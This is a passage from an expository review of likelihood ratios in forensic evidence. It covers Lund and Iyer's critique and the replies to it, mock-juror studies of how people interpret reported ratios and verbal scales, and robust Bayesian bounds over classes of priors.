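They argue that Bayesian theory does not support the second equation. The equation can still give an acceptable answer if the expert's ratio is close to the one the juror would have reached, but someone has to show that it is. The hybrid also fails when two experts report different ratios for the same evidence, because it gives the juror two different posteriors.

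Under Bayesian theory, the juror should treat the expert's statement as evidence and ask how likely this expert would be to make it if the prosecution is right, and how likely if it is wrong. In Lund and Iyer's example, an examiner declares that a sample found on a suspect came from the crime scene. The juror knows nothing about the examiner's record, except that such declarations are more common when they are true than when they are false. If she treats every pair of rates that fits this description as equally plausible, the average rates are 2/3 when the declaration is true and 1/3 when it is false, so its likelihood ratio for her is only 2.

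The juror then learns how the examiner did in tests with known answers. Suppose the examiner declared a common source in 95% of the cases where there was one and in 5% of the cases where there was not. If there were 20 tests of each kind, the juror's ratio rises to about 10. With 100 of each it reaches about 16, and with more tests it approaches 19 (95 divided by 5). The calculation does not use the examiner's own view of how strong the match is. The same method works whether the examiner gives a number, a phrase or a score in arbitrary units, as long as the juror knows how often the examiner gives that answer in each kind of case.

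Lund and Iyer admit that no juror will do this arithmetic in court. They advise experts to report how their methods performed in tests resembling the case, and to discourage jurors from simply adopting their opinion. According to *Subtleties in Bayesian decision-theoretic analysis for forensic findings*, Swofford and colleagues similarly want courts to see the full table of test answers, including how often examiners said "inconclusive", because an error rate alone leaves out information that a factfinder needs. For example, if examiners answer "inconclusive" for 10% of same-source pairs and 30% of different-source pairs, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 1/3.

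Forensic statisticians generally agree that priors are outside an expert's field. Lund and Iyer say the same about the choice of a statistical model. Statisticians can rule out models that fit the data badly, but several usually remain, and Lund and Iyer think expertise can't decide among those. In their view, an expert who reports one ratio has therefore made a personal choice on the jury's behalf.

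This goes too far as a general rule. Two models can both pass a statistical test even though one makes little physical sense, and someone who has spent years measuring glass is better placed than a juror to notice. But Lund and Iyer are right that the choice of model can matter a great deal, and that reporting a single number hides this.

### The glass example

To show how much modelling choices can matter, Lund and Iyer reanalyse a published example of the kind Lindley considered. Police have 10 fragments from a broken window and 5 from a suspect's clothing. The average refractive indices of the two sets differ by only about 0.00001.

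The likelihood ratio depends on two curves that nobody knows exactly, one for how much the refractive index varies within a single pane and one for how much it varies between windows. Lund and Iyer used measurements from 49 places on one pane for the first curve and 2,269 samples of float glass, the ordinary flat glass in windows, for the second.

The 2016 preprint shows how a fairly small choice, the amount of smoothing, affects the likelihood ratio. A textbook had smoothed the 2,269 measurements by three different amounts, producing three between-window curves. When Lund and Iyer applied these curves to the fragments, the likelihood ratios were 196, 184 and 72. All three calculations used the same data and assumed that measurements within a pane follow a normal curve with the same spread.

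The journal version examines such choices more systematically. Lund and Iyer first state a criterion for which curves are plausible. They use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which draws a band around the observed data and accepts any cumulative curve that stays inside it. They then arrange sets of assumptions about the within-pane curve in a diagram that they call an assumptions lattice. The most restrictive assumption is at the bottom, and each line leads upward to a more permissive one:

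- The curve is normal, with a known spread.
- It belongs to a wider family of bell-shaped curves, some of which make extreme values much more common.
- It is symmetric and has a single peak, but can otherwise have any shape.
- It is either symmetric or single-peaked, but need not be both.
- It is any continuous curve at all.

For several of these sets, they calculate the ratio with many curves that pass the test and plot the range from the lowest result to the highest. They call the stack of ranges an uncertainty pyramid. A permissive set contains all the curves in the stricter sets below it, so its full range is at least as wide as theirs. If the range stays narrow even for the most permissive set, a reader need not worry much about which assumptions the expert made. In the glass example, the assumptions substantially affected the ratio. Lund and Iyer add that their ranges are probably too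 narrow, because they tried only some of the possible curves and assumed that the index varies in the same way within every pane.

The width of a pyramid also depends on the criterion for plausibility. One of the between-window curves that Lund and Iyer include has a sudden jump at the refractive index found in the case. With 2,269 samples, the band is wide enough to allow nearly 6% of all windows to share that index. The ratio then falls below 20, because it cannot be much more than 1/0.06. Lund and Iyer concede that an analyst might find the curve unrealistic, but they include it because it meets their stated criterion. A reader who expects the index to vary smoothly between windows has good reason to leave the curve out. The criterion then needs to exclude all such jumps, and the analyst should add that condition before seeing which ratios it removes.

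Their second example shows that a ratio is most sensitive to the analyst's assumptions beyond the range of the data. They simulated 10,000 fingerprints and had software score the similarity of pairs of images. Among 100,000 pairs from different fingers, no score was above 36, while pairs from the same finger scored as high as 227. For a score of 37 or 38, raw frequencies therefore give a denominator of zero and an infinite ratio. Any finite ratio depends on how the analyst extends the distribution of different-finger scores past the data. The strongest evidence often lies in this region, where there are no data to test the extension.

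### The replies

Several groups of forensic statisticians published replies disputing different parts of the argument. Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, accept that decision makers should not adopt an expert's ratio without further thought, but deny that anyone recommends this, writing that Lund and Iyer "argue against a practice that does not exist". They argue that courts normally explore the basis of an expert's probabilities, and that the likelihood ratio remains the most informative summary of the evidence as long as the expert explains how they reached it.

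Lund and Iyer's 2022 paper collects evidence that the practice exists. In 1992, Robertson and Vignaux advised experts in paternity cases to tell the court that their evidence multiplies the odds by a certain number, whatever those odds are. Robertson also co-wrote the 2018 reply. Also in 2018, Biedermann and colleagues suggested that a handwriting expert could say "my findings multiply those odds by one thousand". Both are plain instructions to use the hybrid equation. Gittelson and colleagues concede the theoretical point, so their disagreement with Lund and Iyer is mostly about how experts should talk to courts.

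Aitken and Nordgaard defended the hybrid equation, rejecting the premise that Bayesian theory gives it no support. According to Lund and Iyer, Aitken and Nordgaard imagine one person who has both the juror's background information and the expert's. If only the expert's information affects the probability of the findings under each hypothesis, and only the juror's affects the prior, then this person's posterior odds equal the juror's prior odds times the expert's ratio.

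Lund and Iyer answer that Aitken and Nordgaard's proof needs a stronger assumption than the one stated. The stated assumption is that the juror's extra information is independent of the findings, but the proof requires this independence to hold given a hypothesis and the expert's information. The first condition does not guarantee the second. If two fair coins are tossed, learning that the second landed heads does not change the probability that the first did. But if you already know that both landed the same way up, you can then infer that the first landed heads. Lund and Iyer also object that the expert's "background information" includes modelling assumptions, which a juror need not accept as facts.

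The stronger assumption is sometimes reasonable. For example, an alibi witness's testimony normally has no bearing on how common a refractive index is. But the assumption fails in the brother example, because learning that the brother was in town gives a juror information about who else might have left the blood, which changes the probability of a match if the suspect did not leave it. The hybrid equation is therefore safest when the evidence is about equally probable under every scenario within a hypothesis, and least safe when the juror knows something about the scenarios that the expert does not.

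In a second reply, Aitken and Nordgaard, with Taroni and Biedermann, relied on Good's proof that any measure of the strength of evidence must depend only on the likelihood ratio. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* also uses this proof to present the ratio as the only way to update on evidence. The key step in the proof is to add an irrelevant fact to the evidence, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss. This multiplies the probability of the evidence by the same factor under both hypotheses but should not change the strength of the evidence. Only the ratio of the two probabilities stays the same whatever the factor. Aitken and his colleagues concluded that an expert has no other logically acceptable way to express the value of evidence, and so rejected Lund and Iyer's view that a ratio is only one possible tool for communicating with courts.

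Good's proof doesn't support this conclusion. He assumed a single judge who weighs evidence using the judge's own probabilities, which he said was to avoid the complications of several people with different probabilities. His theorem shows what the judge should calculate but leaves open what an expert should tell the judge. The judge might do better with the expert's test record than with the expert's ratio.

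The forensic speech scientist Geoffrey Morrison denied that ratios have to be personal. *A response to: “NIST experts urge caution in use of courtroom evidence presentation method”* (Morrison, 2017) replies to a press release about Lund and Iyer's paper from their employer, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Morrison grants that some forensic scientists assign ratios from untested judgement, and he is as critical of them as Lund and Iyer are. But he argues that an expert can calculate a ratio from measurements, relevant data and a statistical model, and then test the whole system on pairs of samples whose origin is known. If the system performs well in conditions like those of the case, he argues, the jury can rely on its output. He thinks researchers can usefully ask whether another model would have given a different number, but that the court need not be concerned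 with this.

Morrison accepts that the expert must still use judgement to choose a population of possible sources and to decide whether the data represent it well enough. Morrison would have the expert explain the choice so that the jury can decide whether it is appropriate. If the tests show fair but not good performance, the jury can also use a more cautious ratio than the one reported.

Of the replies, Morrison's comes closest to answering the objection. A juror who knows that a method is well calibrated has a reason to adopt its ratios, whoever built the model. Lund and Iyer's own juror has much the same reason for moving from 2 towards 19. But good average performance does not settle the internal weights in a particular case. A system tested on thousands of unrelated people may be extremely well calibrated and still give the wrong ratio for a juror who suspects the brother. Lund and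 Iyer also point out that a test rarely matches a case exactly. For example, people can disagree about how well a method's results on clear fingerprints predict its results on a smudged one.

### Whether a ratio needs an interval

Scientists normally report a measurement with a margin of error. Forensic statisticians have argued over whether it makes sense to do the same for a likelihood ratio, as in "200, give or take 100", including in a special issue of *Science & Justice* that Morrison edited. On one view, the ratio expresses the expert's own probabilities, which already take account of everything the expert is unsure about, so there is no true value for an interval to contain. On the other view, the ratio is an estimate from limited samples and imperfect measurements, and the court should know how different it might have been with another sample.

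Suppose an examiner finds a feature in both a crime-scene sample and a sample from the suspect. If the suspect is the source, the crime-scene sample is certain to have the feature. If he is not, the probability that it has the feature is the feature's frequency in the population, which the examiner has to estimate from a survey. The table compares two surveys in which 0.5% of people had the feature. The last two columns assume that, before the survey, the examiner considered every frequency equally plausible.

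| People with the feature | Ratio from the survey proportion | Ratio after averaging over possible frequencies | Ratios for the middle 95% of possible frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 167 | 86 to 450 |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 101 | 36 to 830 |

A supporter of the single number would report 167 for the larger survey or 101 for the smaller one. Both are below 200 because the feature may be more common than the survey suggests, and the smaller survey leaves more uncertainty about this. The examiner's uncertainty has already lowered the ratio, so a juror who saw "101, with an interval from 36 to 830" and used 36 to be safe would count that uncertainty twice.

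An interval still shows how far the ratio might move if the examiner surveyed more people, which helps in deciding whether a larger survey is worth its cost. Supporters of the single number can accept this, since they object only to treating the interval as doubt about what the present data imply. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A juror who accepts the examiner's assumptions needs a single number to multiply by, while a lawyer deciding whether to challenge the survey needs to know how much the ratio depends on it.

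Lund and Iyer want an interval for a third reason. They compare the expert to someone taking a measurement on the juror's behalf. The "true value" is the ratio that this juror would reach after carefully reviewing everything the expert considered. The error is the gap between that ratio and the expert's, and the expert's certainty about their own probabilities doesn't reduce it. Averaging over several models doesn't remove the gap, because another person would weight the models differently. Listing the expert's assumptions isn't enough either, because a list doesn't show how much the ratio would change under different assumptions.

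This is a better argument for reporting a range than sampling error is, but it calls for a different kind of range. An interval based on a survey covers one person's uncertainty about a frequency, while an uncertainty pyramid covers a set of people who would choose different models. If an expert reports "between 70 and 200" without saying which kind of range it is, readers can't know whether to take a number from the middle or check their conclusion at both ends.

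As a practical compromise, Morrison proposes using statistical models that automatically give ratios closer to 1 when the output would otherwise vary too much. The court then gets a single number that already includes some caution. People on both sides may accept this, but a reader who sees only the result cannot tell that the caution is there. Meester (2019), in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, discusses what it could mean for a ratio to be uncertain and is more doubtful about the numbers themselves. He sees serious problems in assigning numerical values to probabilities in a legal case and does not think a Bayesian analysis of a whole case is feasible.

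### When the answer may be something else

Lund and Iyer's formula requires a complete list of scenarios. In practice, experts usually compare two proposed hypotheses, and both may be false. In *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio’s of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, Mackor and Prakken examine two criminal cases in which the choice of hypotheses strongly affected the ratio.

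In the first case, an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. Mackor and Prakken assume that two unexplained natural deaths occur in 1 in 850,000 families like hers and that double murder occurs in 1 in 1.7 million. The second figure is only for illustration. They then follow two analyses by the statistician Philip Dawid:

- Compare "she killed them" with "she did not kill them". The deaths are certain under the first hypothesis and have a probability of 1 in 850,000 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 850,000. The prior odds are 1 to 1.7 million.
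- Compare "they died because she killed them" with "they died of unexplained natural causes". Both hypotheses guarantee the deaths, so the ratio is 1. The prior odds are 1 to 2, because double murder is half as common as two natural deaths.

Both analyses give posterior odds of 1 to 2, or a 33% probability of murder. But an expert who reports only the likelihood ratio would give 850,000 in the first analysis and 1 in the second, because the first includes the rarity of natural deaths in the ratio and the second includes it in the prior. Mackor and Prakken prefer the second for rare events, because it makes the court compare two rare explanations instead of noticing only that one of them is rare. The example also weakens the rule that experts must never discuss priors, since an expert who can say how rare such natural deaths are has the same knowledge whether that rarity goes into the ratio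 or the prior.

The second pair of hypotheses does not cover every possibility. One child might have died naturally and the other by violence, or someone else might have killed them. Suppose another explanation of this kind is as common as two natural deaths. The odds of murder against natural deaths are still 1 to 2, but the probability of murder falls from 33% to 20%. A reader can use a ratio for two hypotheses to divide belief between them, but not to decide how much belief the two deserve together.

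A hypothesis can have a high likelihood ratio over a rival even when the evidence has made it less likely. Suppose three explanations start out equally likely, and the evidence has a probability of 0.1 under the first, 0.001 under the second and 0.9 under the third. The ratio of the first to the second is 100, yet the probability of the first falls from 33% to about 10%, because the evidence favours the third far more. Someone who heard only the ratio of 100 would think that the evidence supported the first.

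Mackor and Prakken's second case concerns a Dutch couple who had 56 collisions in car parks in 74 months. Prosecutors charged them with staging the collisions to defraud insurers. The couple said they were poor drivers. An expert from the Netherlands Forensic Institute reported a likelihood ratio of more than a million. The expert's first hypothesis was that the couple had a normal risk of accidents and that many of their collisions had a systematic cause. The second was that they had an extremely high risk of accidents and that every collision was a coincidence.

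One of the two problems Mackor and Prakken found was that the report omitted an assumption, namely that under the first hypothesis the couple had caused exactly 56 collisions on purpose. The probability of seeing 56 collisions was then the probability that the couple had no genuine accidents as well, which is 0.91. This assumption produced a very high ratio, but it also made the first hypothesis much less probable beforehand, since hardly anyone deliberately causes 56 collisions. The judges could not allow for this in their prior without knowing about the assumption.

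The two hypotheses also left out obvious alternatives, such as normal drivers with extraordinarily bad luck. Even a court with perfect prior odds between the two hypotheses could not have calculated a probability of guilt. Two courts convicted the couple. Mackor and Prakken do not conclude that the courts were wrong, because witnesses had also described the same suspicious pattern in all the collisions.

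An expert could make any pair of hypotheses exhaustive by adding a catch-all, "something else happened", but the catch-all has no definite likelihood. It is a composite hypothesis whose scenarios nobody has listed, so the expert can't average the probability of the evidence across them or decide how much weight each should get. Mackor and Prakken acknowledge a related complaint, that the negation of a guilt hypothesis is often not a well-defined event, which makes it hard to say how probable the evidence would be if the negation were true. They reply that the hypotheses must still be exhaustive, because a court that wants a probability of guilt has to account for every possibility.

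A reader can at least put a limit on the effect of unlisted causes, since no likelihood can exceed 1. In the phone shop case, the ratio for the bloodstain was more than a billion. Suppose a reader thinks that, if Mr S did not leave the blood, there is a one in a million chance that some unforeseen cause, such as a mix-up of samples, made a match certain. The reader's own ratio against "Mr S did not leave it" is then just under a million, however rare the DNA profile is. In general, if unlisted causes have an internal weight of c and might have made the evidence certain, the reader cannot count on a ratio much above 1/c, even if the expert's figure is far larger.

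Mackor and Prakken recommend that experts should preferably not report ratios for pairs of hypotheses that cannot reasonably count as exhaustive. If they do, they should warn the court that it cannot derive a probability for either one. Mackor and Prakken (2026) explain in *Over voor juristen (on)begrijpelijke rapportages door deskundigen* that a pair may count as exhaustive when nobody can think of a reasonable alternative, as when other evidence shows that one of two brothers must be the offender. An expert can sometimes use statistics to advise on whether a pair is exhaustive, but the court has to make the final judgement, and later evidence may overturn it.

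Withholding all such ratios would deprive readers of useful information. When a defendant stays silent, for example, ENFSI lets the expert adopt an alternative, which will often leave out some possibilities. Instead of withholding the ratio, the expert could give the probability of the findings under each explanation anyone has proposed and state that the list may be incomplete. Readers can then update the odds among the listed explanations and decide how much probability to reserve for unlisted ones.

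## How people understand reported ratios

A well-reported ratio helps readers only if they can combine it with what they already believe. Researchers have tested this by giving mock jurors an expert's findings and measuring how much their opinions change. In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 such papers to find out how forensic scientists should present ratios so that judges, jurors and lawyers understand them best. They concluded that the existing research does not answer this, since almost all the experimenters had set out to answer a different question. None of the experimenters tested a ratio put into words, such as "the findings are much more probable if he left the trace than if someone else did", although ENFSI offers wording like this.

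### Working out which ratio a reader used

An experimenter can divide a participant's posterior odds by their prior odds to find the likelihood ratio the participant used. Morrison and colleagues call this the effective likelihood ratio. Someone who puts the odds of guilt at 1:10 before the expert speaks and 1:2 afterwards has used a ratio of 5, whatever number the expert gave.

With a few exceptions, participants gave more weight to larger ratios. But most experimenters compared only two values, one fairly small and one very large. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried five, participants responded about equally to ratios of 5 and 55, and about equally to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people sort ratios into low and high, with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If this guess is right, a juror would respond about equally to ratios of 500 and 500,000, even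 though, with prior odds of 1:10,000, the first should give a posterior of about 5% and the second 98%.

### Large ratios move people too little

In nearly every study, the average effective ratio was weaker than the ratio the expert reported, usually by a wide margin. A reported ratio of 1 million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. With prior odds of 1:1,000, a ratio of 1 million gives a posterior of 99.9%, while a ratio of 10 gives about 1%.

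Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, recruited 541 American adults online to read about a sexual assault. The suspect had been near the scene, but he had a credible alibi and did not fit the victim's first description. Participants estimated the chances of guilt twice, first after reading that a forensic test was inconclusive and again after reading that his DNA or shoe matched a trace at the scene. Some read that the likelihood ratio was 100 or 1 million. Others read that the chance of a randomly chosen person or shoe matching (the random match probability) was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1 million. The rest read that the match gave "moderate" or "very strong" support.

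About half the participants typed their odds of guilt as a number, and their median effective ratio was only 1.5. The others ticked a box on a 17-step scale where each step multiplied the odds by about ten. The stronger evidence moved this group up about two steps, as a ratio of 100 should, and the weaker evidence about one step, as a ratio of 10 should. Thompson and Newman suggest that people find it easier to tick an extreme number than to think of one. Morrison and colleagues reply that participants may have chosen a position on the scale without paying much attention to the numbers. Some of the apparent underweighting therefore depends on how experimenters collect the answers. In studies that ask for whole percentages from 1 to 99, participants cannot express an effective ratio above 9,801.

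Participants may also have good reasons to discount an expert's ratio. Thompson and Newman asked them to estimate the chances that an innocent man would be incriminated by a coincidental match (r), a laboratory error (e) or planted evidence (f). If a guilty man is certain to match, the ratio that follows from these estimates is:

LR = 1 / [f + (1 − f) × (r + (1 − r) × e)]

A juror who thinks error and planting each have a 1 in 1,000 chance should treat a 1 in 1 million chance of a coincidental match as a likelihood ratio of only about 500. By this standard, the people who ticked boxes gave the DNA roughly the right weight and the shoeprint too little. Those who typed odds gave the evidence far too little weight, since their own estimates implied a median ratio of about 98.

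So a juror who changes their odds less than the expert's ratio implies may still have understood it. Lund and Iyer's juror would also change their odds less, because they treat the expert's statement as evidence to assess. In seven of the papers, experimenters asked about guilt even though the expert's ratio concerned only the source of a trace. Morrison and colleagues recommend asking about the source, and asking participants for both their own posterior and the one that would follow if they applied the expert's ratio. The second answer would distinguish people who cannot use the ratio from people who do not believe it.

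They also want future experimenters to collect prior and posterior odds from the same people, use cases where the prior odds are far from even, and test several ratios on each side of the suspected boundary. They want participants to watch testimony on video with a transcript available, and eventually to discuss it in groups, as jurors do.

### Weak support that counts against

Small ratios cause a different problem when experts put them into words. Kristy Martire, one of the review's authors, ran an experiment in 2013 with a ratio of 4.5, which the scale she used translates as "weak or limited" support. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the US National Association of Science Writers, mock jurors who read the number thought the defendant slightly more guilty than before, as they should, but those who read the words thought him less guilty. Psychologists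 call this the weak evidence effect.

In 2014 Martire's team gave 404 students and online participants a summary of a burglary trial and compared four ways of presenting the same evidence. The percentages are the share of participants who showed the effect:

| Presentation | Weak evidence effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| Words with the whole verbal scale and its numbers | 32% |
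| Number alone | 13% |

One plausible explanation is that people hear "weak support" as a criticism of the prosecution's case, much as they would hear "weak excuse". The whole scale shows them that even weak support favours the prosecution. But in the 2013 work the effect did not appear when the weak support favoured the defence, so the word cannot be the only cause. If laboratories follow SWGDAM's advice to report ratios as low as 4 but report them only in words, many readers may update in the wrong direction.

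### Taking the ratio for the odds

Readers can also give a ratio too much weight by treating it as the odds of guilt, a form of the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and Newman showed participants two fallacious statements and asked whether each was a correct interpretation of what the expert said. One was that the DNA was 100 times more likely to have come from the defendant than from a random person. Of the participants who had read a ratio, 86% accepted at least one of the statements, compared with 78% of those who had read a random match probability and 26% of those who had read only words. Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average.

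These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The false statements closely resembled the numerical testimony, so participants who skimmed could easily have accepted them. The error is less common when researchers infer it from people's own estimates. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants a video of an expert who reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000 for a comparison of voices. Among those who heard no explanation of the ratio, 17% gave posterior odds that pointed to the fallacy. The 17% excludes people who gave such an answer after starting with even odds, because for them it was correct.

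Professionals make the mistake too. Taroni and Aitken gave people extracts from real cases, three of which contained the fallacy. On average, forensic medicine students accepted these three as correct 69% of the time, forensic science students 32% and criminal justice professionals 15%.

### Putting ratios into words

A verbal scale assigns a phrase to each range of ratios. In *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues trace the first forensic scale to a 1987 proposal by Ian Evett, who based it on Harold Jeffreys's *Theory of Probability* (1939). Jeffreys had graded Bayes factors for scientific hypotheses, and the statisticians Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery published a revised version of his scale in 1995. Forensic scales now differ greatly from both versions.

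| Ratio | ENFSI's example scale | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak support | Substantial | Positive |
| 15 | Moderate support | Strong | Positive |
| 50 | Moderate support | Very strong | Strong |
| 200 | Moderately strong support | Decisive | Very strong |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Decisive | Very strong |

A ratio of 50 is therefore "moderate", "strong" or "very strong" depending on which scale the writer uses. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* suggests that the enormous ratios from DNA pushed the forensic scales upwards. The scales may also differ because their users start from different priors. Scientists often compare two theories that both seemed plausible beforehand, and with even prior odds a ratio of 50 gives a probability of 98%. If a city full of other people could be suspects, the same ratio leaves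 the probability low. A word like "strong" suits some priors better than others, but readers can't learn which from the scale.

Lund and Iyer object that nobody can multiply prior odds by a phrase. Even a juror who has the verbal scale gets only a range. On ENFSI's scale, "very strong support" covers likelihood ratios from 10,000 to 1 million, so prior odds of 1:100,000 could become a probability anywhere between 9% and 91%. The English Regulator's guidance prohibits inferring a number from a verbal term (see *Current state*), which rules out even this step. Marquis and colleagues add that words cannot be coherently combined with other evidence, and that scientists run out of words at the top of the scale, where one phrase may have to cover both 10,000 and a billion.

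There is still a reasonable case for using words instead of numbers. Evett thought that a phrase such as "the results strongly support" would keep scientists from giving an opinion on the proposition itself. Many readers are also uncomfortable with numbers. A number looks more precise than a phrase and can suggest a calculation that nobody made. When Martire's team asked handwriting examiners to judge how common various features were, the examiners' answers were wrong by 20 percentage points on average.

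But using a phrase instead of a number hides a poor estimate without improving it, and examiners can also choose the wrong phrase. In the European face comparison tests, the answer scale had a range of ratios beside each phrase. For a typical pair of images of the same person, about three quarters of examiners still chose a phrase stronger than the calculated ratio justified. Marquis and colleagues would keep the phrases for now, but only next to a number. They expect that people would not need the phrases if they were as used to likelihood ratios as they are to kilograms.

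The choice of format may matter less than these arguments suggest. *Current state* describes an experiment in which Bali and Martire gave people a whole expert report instead of a short extract. Readers gave the evidence similar weight whether the conclusion was a ratio, a random match probability, a phrase or a categorical opinion. Earlier experiments found differences, so this result needs repeating. Still, it gives experts little reason to avoid numbers for fear of confusing people.

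### Tables, graphs and explanations

If readers struggle to multiply prior odds by the likelihood ratio, the reporter can do it for them. *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* suggests a table with a few example prior odds and the posterior odds that result from each. Such a table makes it clear that the posterior odds depend on the prior odds as well as the ratio.

In two experiments, participants updated far less than the reported likelihood ratio warranted. Nance and Morris told former jurors and members of a jury pool about a ratio of 25, and gave some of them a chart of prior probabilities with the matching posteriors. The median effective ratios, meaning the ratios implied by how much participants updated, ranged from 4.5 to 9.0 without the chart and from 4.1 to 5.4 with it. A juror who began at 20% could have read off a posterior of 86%, but an effective ratio of 5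 leads to only 56%. The chart supplied the posteriors, so difficulty with arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation. The participants either ignored the chart or did not trust the ratio. In a later experiment with a ratio in the thousands, the median effective ratio was 7.0 both with and without the chart.

Bayer and colleagues got better results. When they added a verbal scale, with or without a graph of posteriors, the median effective ratio reached the right order of magnitude. But they used different answer scales for priors and posteriors, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how Bayer's team had calculated the effective ratios.

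Explaining the ratio has not helped much either. In the voice experiment, Thompson and colleagues had the expert explain to some participants what a ratio means and how to apply it. After excluding people whose even prior odds made their answers ambiguous, they found that 7 of 232 participants who heard the explanation used the ratio exactly as Bayes' theorem requires, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. The fallacy rate was 13% with the explanation and 17% without it, which the researchers did not consider evidence of an improvement. The explanation may have been less effective because its first example used even prior odds, which make the fallacy look correct, and because it used a ratio of 4 instead of the 30 or 3,000 in the testimony. Morrison and colleagues recommend that future explanations use the actual ratio and uneven odds, and that charts show odds instead of percentages.

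The evidence best supports putting the number first, particularly when it is small, and printing the whole scale beside any phrase. A table of posteriors is worth including because it shows readers how much the posterior depends on their prior, but they may not use it. A shorter alternative, which none of the 17 papers tested, is to state the threshold prior, the smallest prior that the evidence would raise to a given posterior.

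## Conclusions that hold across a class of priors

A table of posteriors shows what follows from a few example priors, but a reader's own prior may not be among them. In *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients*, Hildreth (1963) listed what a statistician might send after analysing an observation for a distant client. The client holds the prior and will make the decision, but the two have trouble exchanging information. James Dickey argued in 1973 that a scientific report should show the effect of the data on a range of priors, chosen to reflect real uncertainty about the subject. As *Remarks on Bayesian studies from 1963* recounts, Mosteller and Wallace also recommended studying how results vary with the prior, after using Bayesian methods to work out who wrote the disputed Federalist Papers. They thought that "bracketing the prior is often easy".

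Robust Bayesian analysis is the general method for finding prior-robust conclusions. The analyst calculates the lowest and highest posterior that any prior in a stated class gives. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994) defines the field more broadly as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, including the likelihoods as well as the prior.

In *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, Sivaganesan (1993) credits Good with first expressing the idea that vague prior information calls for a class of priors, and Berger with reviving it in 1984 and laying the foundations of the field. Peter Walley developed a related theory, imprecise probability, which describes an opinion by a lower and an upper probability rather than a single number. In *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, Pericchi (1998) reports that Walley proved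 people can behave consistently without precise probabilities.

A class of priors may be a collection of priors that different reasonable people could hold, or it may describe one person's vague opinion. The calculations are much the same in both cases, but some of the objections below apply mainly to the second.

### Ways to define a class

Suppose a scientist wants to know whether an unknown quantity is positive. The scientist measures it once and gets 2, with a normally distributed measurement error whose standard deviation is 1. If the prior is a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on 1 with a variance of 1/2, which gives a 92% probability that the quantity is positive.

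The simplest class is an interval of probabilities, such as all priors that give "positive" a probability between 40% and 60%. An interval worked well for the fair and unfair coins because each hypothesis gave the evidence a single probability. Here it allows posteriors from 0 to 100%, because it limits the total probability of a composite hypothesis but not how that probability is spread over the values the hypothesis includes. One person with a prior in the class might think that the quantity, if positive, is around 1,000. For this person, a measurement of 2 practically rules out a positive value. Another might think that the quantity, if negative, is around −1,000, and the same measurement would make this person practically certain that it is positive. Pericchi makes a similar complaint about classes that limit the probabilities of several ranges of values, which are natural to elicit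 from people but allow "very wild priors".

An ε-contamination class limits the whole shape of the prior. It contains every prior of the form:

π = (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × q

Here π₀ is a base prior, q is any other prior, and ε is the weight given to q. With ε = 0.1, each prior in the class is 90% base prior and 10% another prior. Sivaganesan traces the use of this class in Bayesian analysis to Peter Huber in 1973.

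DeRobertis and Hartigan proposed the density-ratio class in 1981. In a simple version, each reader may multiply the base prior's weight on each value by any factor from 1 to k, then rescale the total to 1. The posterior probability of "positive" is lowest when the reader multiplies the weight on every negative value by k and leaves the positive ones unchanged, which divides the odds by k. It is highest when the reader does the reverse, which multiplies the odds by k. In the example, the base posterior odds are 11.7. With k = 2, they range from 5.9 to 23.4, so the probability ranges from 85% to 96%. In the general version, the limits can differ from value to value, and Pericchi warns that choosing them can be very difficult.

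### The bounds for ε-contamination

To find the lowest and highest posterior for a set of values C, such as all positive values, the analyst needs four numbers:

- m, the probability of the data averaged over the base prior
- P₀, the posterior probability of C under the base prior
- s, the highest likelihood that any value inside C gives the data
- t, the highest likelihood that any value outside C gives the data

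Because the data are a continuous measurement, m, s and t are densities, but the arithmetic is the same.

Under a mixed prior, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(C | data) = [(1 − ε) × m × P₀ + ε × u] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × (u + v)]

The contaminating prior q contributes u from values inside C and v from values outside it. A larger v lowers the posterior because it appears only in the denominator, and a larger u raises it. The worst q for C therefore puts all its weight outside C, on the value that makes the data most probable, so that u = 0 and v = t. The most favourable q puts all its weight on the best value inside C, so that u = s and v = 0. This gives:

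lowest = (1 − ε) × m × P₀ / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × t]

highest = [(1 − ε) × m × P₀ + ε × s] / [(1 − ε) × m + ε × s]

In the measurement example m = 0.104 and P₀ = 0.921. The positive value that best explains a measurement of 2 is 2 itself, so s = 0.399. The best value that is not positive is 0, so t = 0.054. With ε = 0.1:

lowest = (0.9 × 0.104 × 0.921) / (0.9 × 0.104 + 0.1 × 0.054) = 0.87

highest = (0.9 × 0.104 × 0.921 + 0.1 × 0.399) / (0.9 × 0.104 + 0.1 × 0.399) = 0.94

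The scientist can then report that, for every prior in the class, the quantity is at least 87% likely to be positive. The table shows the range for other values of ε.

| ε | Lowest posterior | Highest posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 98% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

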